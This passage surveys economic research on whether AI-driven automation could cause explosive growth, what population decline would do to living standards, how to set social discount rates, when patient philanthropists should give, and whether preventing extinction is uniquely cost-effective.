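In response to the usual objection that natural resources will limit growth, Trammell and Korinek say that resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. If resources kept earning 5% of income, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times today, so technical progress of 1% a year would produce 20% annual growth. If resources eventually become a hard limit, growth could slow again, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

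Research may have its own bottlenecks. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and if most research is like that, adding millions of virtual researchers only brings growth closer to a fixed limit. Large AI systems might divide up research better than human teams do, and the limit might rise as hardware improves, but Trammell and Korinek admit that this is speculation. Research may also need information that only real economic activity produces. AI improved quickly when developers learned to use internet text, and the next source may be records of what people learn on the job, which buying more chips doesn't increase.

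Another obstacle is that AI could make research less profitable. Companies pay for research because an innovation earns money until a rival improves on it. If AI helps the rivals too, that period gets shorter and companies have less reason to invest. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating part of the research process slows growth for this reason.

The survey's equations don't include regulation, but a law that reserved some essential tasks for people would have the same effect as tasks that machines can't do, and labour would remain the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek do discuss the related idea of permanently steering technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. They expect this to be very inefficient and therefore hard to keep up.

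William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an AI-driven take-off, such as faster growth or a sharp rise in information technology's share of capital, and found none. Updating his tests to 2025 didn't change that conclusion. The counterargument is that such statistics would show few early signs of a take-off that starts in research. If so, they can neither refute nor support that theory before a take-off happens.

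Stock prices react to AI sooner than economic growth does. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) measured the volatility that major American AI companies share and separated events that shook only their industry from those that shook the whole economy. The AI shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. This identifies which news matters to AI investors, but not how much growth they expect.

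By 2026, some of the same economists were studying a much shorter period. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years from 2026 to 2030, with AI automating a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers having to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. The other two assume "substantial" and "extreme" change. AI's long-run effect on growth is still an open question. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reports that Jones's latest work contrasts explosive growth with a future limited by bottlenecks, and that Tom Davidson finds that an explosion through automated AI research would require demanding conditions.

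### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Without automation, the ideas equation depends on the number of people, which may soon start to fall. In the United Nations figures that Jones used, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, and those in Italy and Spain had 1.3. A stable population needs slightly more than two. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, so Jones worked out what happens when the population shrinks at a constant rate, η.

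In the simplest version, ideas don't get harder to find, and the growth rate is proportional to the population. If the population falls by 1% a year, the growth rate also falls by 1% a year, from 1% to 0.99% and so on. Added up over all future time, these shrinking growth rates come to a finite sum, just as a shrinking hazard rate does. The sum is today's growth rate, g, divided by η, so

long-run income per person = today's income × e^(g/η)

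With both rates at 1%, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's level while the population dwindles towards zero. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, income levels off only 60% to 90% above today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It happens because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. Even a small population, if it stays constant, keeps adding ideas, so living standards keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly.

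Waiting too long to intervene can make population decline permanent. In a second model, parents choose how many children to have without considering that their children's ideas will benefit everyone. A planner who considers this benefit and takes over early enough chooses a growing population with rising incomes. But as the population shrinks, the stock of ideas per person grows, and the ideas that one more child would add matter less. In Jones's calibration, once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, even the planner lets the population decline.

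Jones doesn't offer this as a forecast. He names AI as one thing that could prevent it, since automation might produce enough ideas for living standards to keep rising with fewer people, but the model doesn't include that possibility. In Trammell and Korinek's equations, automated research alone would probably not sustain growth even with a constant population, if Bloom's estimate holds for machines. Automated production would sustain it, because capital could then grow without workers.

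More people also means less land, water and timber for each of them. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weighed this cost against the benefit of extra ideas. They compared populations that stay at different sizes forever, and assumed that knowledge slowly decays, so that income settles at a fixed level. For each 1% of extra population, long-run income per person changes by

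(λ/β − resource share) / (1 − capital share) per cent

The paper puts λ/β between 0.2 and 0.5, the resource share between 2% and 8%, and the capital share between 30% and 40%. With these values, a population 10% larger would be between 1.7% and 8% richer per person. The resource share would have to be about ten times as high for the larger population to be poorer per person.

Both this result and the survey's answer on natural resources depend on the resource share staying low. Eden and Kuruc point out that the share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled. But Trammell and Korinek note that it may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If that progress slowed while population and capital kept growing, the share could rise.

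In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2024) later raised a more basic doubt about the benefit of extra ideas. A larger population produces ideas faster, but people are also born at a faster rate. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, the hundred-billionth person born from now on finds the same stock of ideas as in a smaller world, only at an earlier date. Kuruc concludes that, to a first approximation, population size changes when these people live but not their living standards.

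## How much the future should count, and when to spend on it

Most spending on safety or research costs people something now and benefits other people later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the later benefits count. Economists usually start from a rule that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1928:

social discount rate = ρ + γ × growth rate of consumption

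Here ρ is pure time preference and γ is the curvature of utility. With a ρ of 2% a year, welfare 100 years from now gets about 14% of the weight of welfare today, and with a ρ of 0.1% it gets about 90%. The formula includes growth because later people will probably be richer. The British government sets ρ at 1.5%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, which gives a rate of 3.5% for projects of up to 30 years. With the same γ and growth, someone who counts all welfare equally, and so sets ρ at zero, would still discount money at 2% a year.

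Small differences in the discount rate matter a lot over a century. In the debate over climate change, William Nordhaus proposed 6% a year, based on the return to capital, and Nicholas Stern proposed 1.5%, out of fairness to later generations. A pound in 100 years is worth about 0.3p today at Nordhaus's rate and 23p at Stern's.

### What the discount rate implies for the old and the young

Most models of this dispute have only one generation alive at a time. In Eden's model generations overlap, and a view about the discount rate then commits a policy-maker to a view about today's old and today's young. The argument takes three steps:

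1. Suppose a policy-maker thinks that £1 for an 80-year-old today is as good as £M for a 20-year-old today. If M is 1, age makes no difference. If M is below 1, the young have priority.
2. The 20-year-old could save the £M until the age of 80. At a market interest rate of 6%, it would grow to £33M. People who can save and borrow freely at that rate adjust their saving until a little more now and the saved amount later are equally good to them. A policy-maker who respects their choices has to agree.
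3. So £1 for an 80-year-old today is as good as £33M for an 80-year-old in 60 years' time. The social discount rate, by definition, converts one into the other.

Therefore (1 + social discount rate)^60 = 33 × M. At Nordhaus's 6%, M is 1. At Stern's 1.5%, the left-hand side is 2.4, so M is about 0.07, which means £7 for a 20-year-old is worth as much as £100 for an 80-year-old. (Eden's figure, $6, comes from an approximation.) If some people would like to borrow but can't, M is even lower.

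Eden's 2021 working paper argued in the other direction, from a view about old and young to a discount rate. Someone who would give up £100 for the old to provide at least £50 for the young, but not for any smaller amount, has an M of 0.5. With a market rate of 6%, this permits a social discount rate of about 4.8%, still far above Stern's.

In this result, caring about future generations leads a planner to neglect pensioners because most people discount their own old age. By their own standards, they would have better lives if they consumed more when young and less when old. A planner who counts every generation equally wants to give all of them such lives, and only today's elderly lose, since they have already had their youth. If people's own ρ is 4% and γ is 1, this planner gives 80-year-olds a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume. That share depends heavily on γ, rising to about 31% when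 γ is 2 and 79% when γ is 10.

Eden concludes that three attractive principles conflict: treating people of all ages equally, treating people equally regardless of when they are born, and respecting people's own decisions about saving. A policy-maker can favour the young, discount later generations, or decide that people save too little for their own good. The other option is to give up a single objective and apply different principles to pensions and to the climate. Eden does not choose among these options.

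Step 2 is the easiest to dispute. Millner and Heal discuss an argument by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy that saving decisions reveal only what a person wants at the time. At 80, the same person may wish they had saved more, but by then they have already spent the money. If the older self's wishes also count, a policy-maker can be more patient than the market without replacing anybody's preferences with their own.

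The conflict is also milder if the market rate is lower. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own their homes outright and others buy leases that can run for centuries. The price difference between the two shows what people will pay today for ownership that starts after the lease ends. Giglio and colleagues use these prices to estimate that the long-run rate is at most 2.6%, although property earns about 6% on average. At 2.6%, Stern's 1.5% requires an M of 0.52 instead of 0.07. But those prices concern payments more than a century away, and Eden's argument depends on the interest rate people face when saving over a lifetime.

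### Markets, ethics and a committee

Economists who base the discount rate on market returns argue that a government shouldn't accept a 3% return if it could earn 6% elsewhere and leave later generations more. Millner and Heal think this makes sense in some situations, but not for the distant future. People who aren't yet born don't trade in today's markets, and government bonds rarely run for longer than 30 years. Market prices also leave out the damage from carbon emissions. Taxing emissions would change the return on investment, and economists can't work out the new return from today's prices.

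The alternative is to choose ρ and γ on ethical grounds. One way to choose γ is to imagine taking £1 from someone and giving it to a person half as rich, and to ask how much of the £1 could be lost in the transfer before it stopped being worthwhile. An answer of half implies a γ of 1, and an answer of three-quarters implies a γ of 2.

The usual argument for a ρ of zero is that nobody's welfare should count for less because of when they were born. Critics usually object that this demands too much of the present generation, because if enough generations follow, even a tiny benefit to each of them outweighs everything the present generation has. In a simple savings model with a γ of 2 and a 5% return, a society with a ρ of zero consumes only 2.4% of its wealth each year, about half of the income from that wealth.

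Economists who had published on discounting gave very different discount rates when surveyed. At the lowest rate, $1 million in 100 years' time is worth $1 million today, and at the highest it is worth $2. Millner and Heal don't expect argument to settle this disagreement, so they look for fair ways to combine the different views.

One way to combine different views on discounting is to average the values they place on a future benefit. The more distant the benefit, the closer the resulting discount rate gets to the lowest rate in the group. Suppose half of a committee discounts at 1% a year and half at 5%. Averaging their values gives a rate of about 3% for a benefit next year, 1.7% for one in 100 years and 1.1% for one in 500 years. The rate falls because the 5% members put almost no value on very distant benefits, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% members.

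This causes trouble when a policy is large enough to change the growth path. Today's committee may want its successors to save a lot, but when the time comes, the successors apply the higher short-term rate to their own consumption and save less. Each committee has to plan around what later ones will do. (Pitsuwan's game between generations has the same sequential form.)

Voting can do better than adding up members' welfare judgements, because a majority always prefers its outcome. Suppose three members have a ρ of 0.1%, 1% and 4%, and γ is 1. If every committee adds up its members' judgements with equal weights, the economy behaves as if ρ were about 0.27%, because the most patient member has disproportionate influence. If each committee instead votes on how much to consume now, the median member wins, and ρ is 1%. Millner and Heal find that the methods they review all lead to very low discount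 rates for safe benefits in the far future, closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's. Eden's argument implies that anyone who accepts that conclusion must also accept a strong preference for the young, or reject one of her other principles.

### Saving while others spend

A donor can't set the social discount rate but can decide when to give. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies this decision for a donor who is more patient than the cause's other funders.

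The Ramsey rule shows why such a donor might wait. Suppose investments earn 5% a year, of which two percentage points reflect other people's ρ and three reflect growth. A pound saved for a year becomes £1.05, but its recipients are richer by then, so each pound does 3% less good. For a donor with a ρ of zero, the gift therefore does about 2% more good for each year of waiting, and about seven times as much after a century, while a donor with a ρ of 2% gains nothing by waiting.

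If γ is 1 and a fund ignores everyone else, it should spend a share ρ of its wealth each year. With £1 million earning 5%, a patient fund with a ρ of 0.1% would spend £1,000 in the first year, and an impatient fund with a ρ of 2% would spend £20,000. The patient fund would then grow by 4.9% a year and the impatient one by 3%. The patient fund's annual spending would overtake the impatient fund's after about 158 years, when each would be spending about £2.3 million a year.

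The calculation changes if both funders pay for the same public good, such as research on pandemics, and care only about total spending on it. The impatient funder wants that total to grow by 3% a year, and the patient funder wants it to grow by 4.9%. Trammell found that, in the simplest settings, the impatient funder does all the spending early on and the patient funder does all of it later.

Suppose each of the two funds above fixes its plan in advance and takes the other's plan as given. The impatient fund then pays for everything for 152 years, until its money runs out, and the patient fund pays for everything after that. The patient fund would be mistaken to spend even the £1,000 it would otherwise have spent in the first year, because the impatient fund would respond by holding back some of its own money.

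The impatient fund also has the advantage of moving first. Because the patient fund will take over once the impatient fund's money runs out, the impatient fund can spend faster than it otherwise would. If it exploits this fully, its money runs out after about 108 years instead of 152, and total spending drops by about 60% when the patient fund takes over. The patient fund would prefer the impatient fund to last longer, but could only make that happen by refusing to pay, which would hurt the cause it supports.

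All of this assumes that the money will still be available for the founder's aims. A government might confiscate it, or later trustees might lose interest in those aims. The yearly chance of such a loss has to be subtracted from the yearly gain from waiting. In the example with a 2% annual gain, a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund cuts the century's gain from a factor of seven to less than three, and a 2% chance eliminates it. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview, Trammell argued that waiting is worthwhile despite financial risks and changes in society's values, partly because later donors will know more about what works. Whether that is right depends on the size of the yearly risk, which is hard to judge because few funds have been meant to last for centuries.

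Good opportunities may also disappear. The example assumes that a pound does 3% less good each year. If other donors pay for the cheapest projects first, or if a problem gets worse while the fund waits, the figure could exceed 5%, and then the fund should spend now. Research might uncover new opportunities, but this is a guess about a particular cause and not a general reason to wait.

Extinction risk is the hardest case for a patient donor, since a fund is useless if nobody survives to spend it. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post in favour of waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. But a patient fund can keep its money in reserve and spend it when the danger is greatest, if its managers recognise the moment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example could support either spending soon or waiting,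 since the hazard rate peaks within decades but most of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

### Is preventing extinction in a class of its own?

The Ramsey rule compares people's consumption at different dates and assumes that there will be people. But some policies, including those in Méjean and colleagues' climate model, also affect how many people ever live. Many philosophers think this consideration outweighs all others. Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe. Survivors could rebuild, but extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

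In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept this argument's ethical assumptions that ρ is zero and that every good life has equal value whenever it is lived. But they question whether the population would recover.

They assume that governments care only about people alive now and have divided their safety budgets so that the last pound spent on each risk does the same good. Consider one disaster that would kill everyone and another that would kill 10%. The last pound spent on the smaller disaster must reduce its probability by ten times as much to save as many current lives. A small donor who cares about all generations then needs to know only how many future lives would be lost in each disaster. If the smaller disaster left the population 10% lower forever, a donation to prevent either one would do equal good. If the population recovered,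 preventing extinction would be the better choice. If the population stayed 20% lower, preventing the smaller disaster would do twice as much good.

Alexandrie and Eden use the term "long-term value ratio" for the percentage of future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. The ratio is always 1 for extinction, but for smaller disasters it depends on what determines how many children people have.

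| Model of fertility | Only people die | People and capital are lost in equal proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | Near 0 | Near 0, or 1 if natural resources are lost too |
| Barro–Becker | Below 1 for losses under about 13%, above 1 for larger losses | 1 |

If social norms determine family size, survivors of a disaster have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population never catches up. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so incomes rise, people have more children, and the population returns to its old level. Of the three models, only the Malthusian one clearly supports Parfit.

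The model by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a common tool for studying modern fertility, includes two opposing effects. Survivors of a disaster are richer because fewer people share the same machines and buildings, so they can afford more children. But their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. With standard parameter values, the second effect is stronger after a large disaster, and the population ends up proportionally even smaller than the disaster left it. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this shows only that a ratio above 1 is possible.

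Their result for disasters that also destroy capital is more robust. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages therefore stay the same, so families have the same number of children, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. Alexandrie later noted that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people.

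The same logic makes saving lives today look extremely valuable. A charity can save a life with bed nets for about $5,000. Giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the world's population then stays one eight-billionth larger forever, and 10^24 people are still to live, each $100 produces about 275 billion future lives. This is roughly 1,000 times an existing estimate for spending on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take the number literally, because it implies that each person saved today adds 125 trillion people to the future, which requires today's fertility patterns to last more or less forever.

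Parfit's argument could still hold if resource limits return in the very long run, for instance because people who tend to have large families gradually make up more of the population. Even then, a donor might do as much good by preserving farmland or other scarce resources, since these would limit future population.

The comparison also assumes that each disaster is a separate problem with its own budget. A forum post on the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that a pound spent on pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. The post concludes that this narrows the differences between causes but does not show which is most cost-effective.

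The assumption about governments matters more. If governments neglected all disasters equally, the ratio would still rank the disasters correctly. But if they neglect extinction more than floods or ordinary epidemics, the cheapest ways of preventing extinction are still available, and a donor could do more good by funding those, even if no population ever recovered from a disaster.
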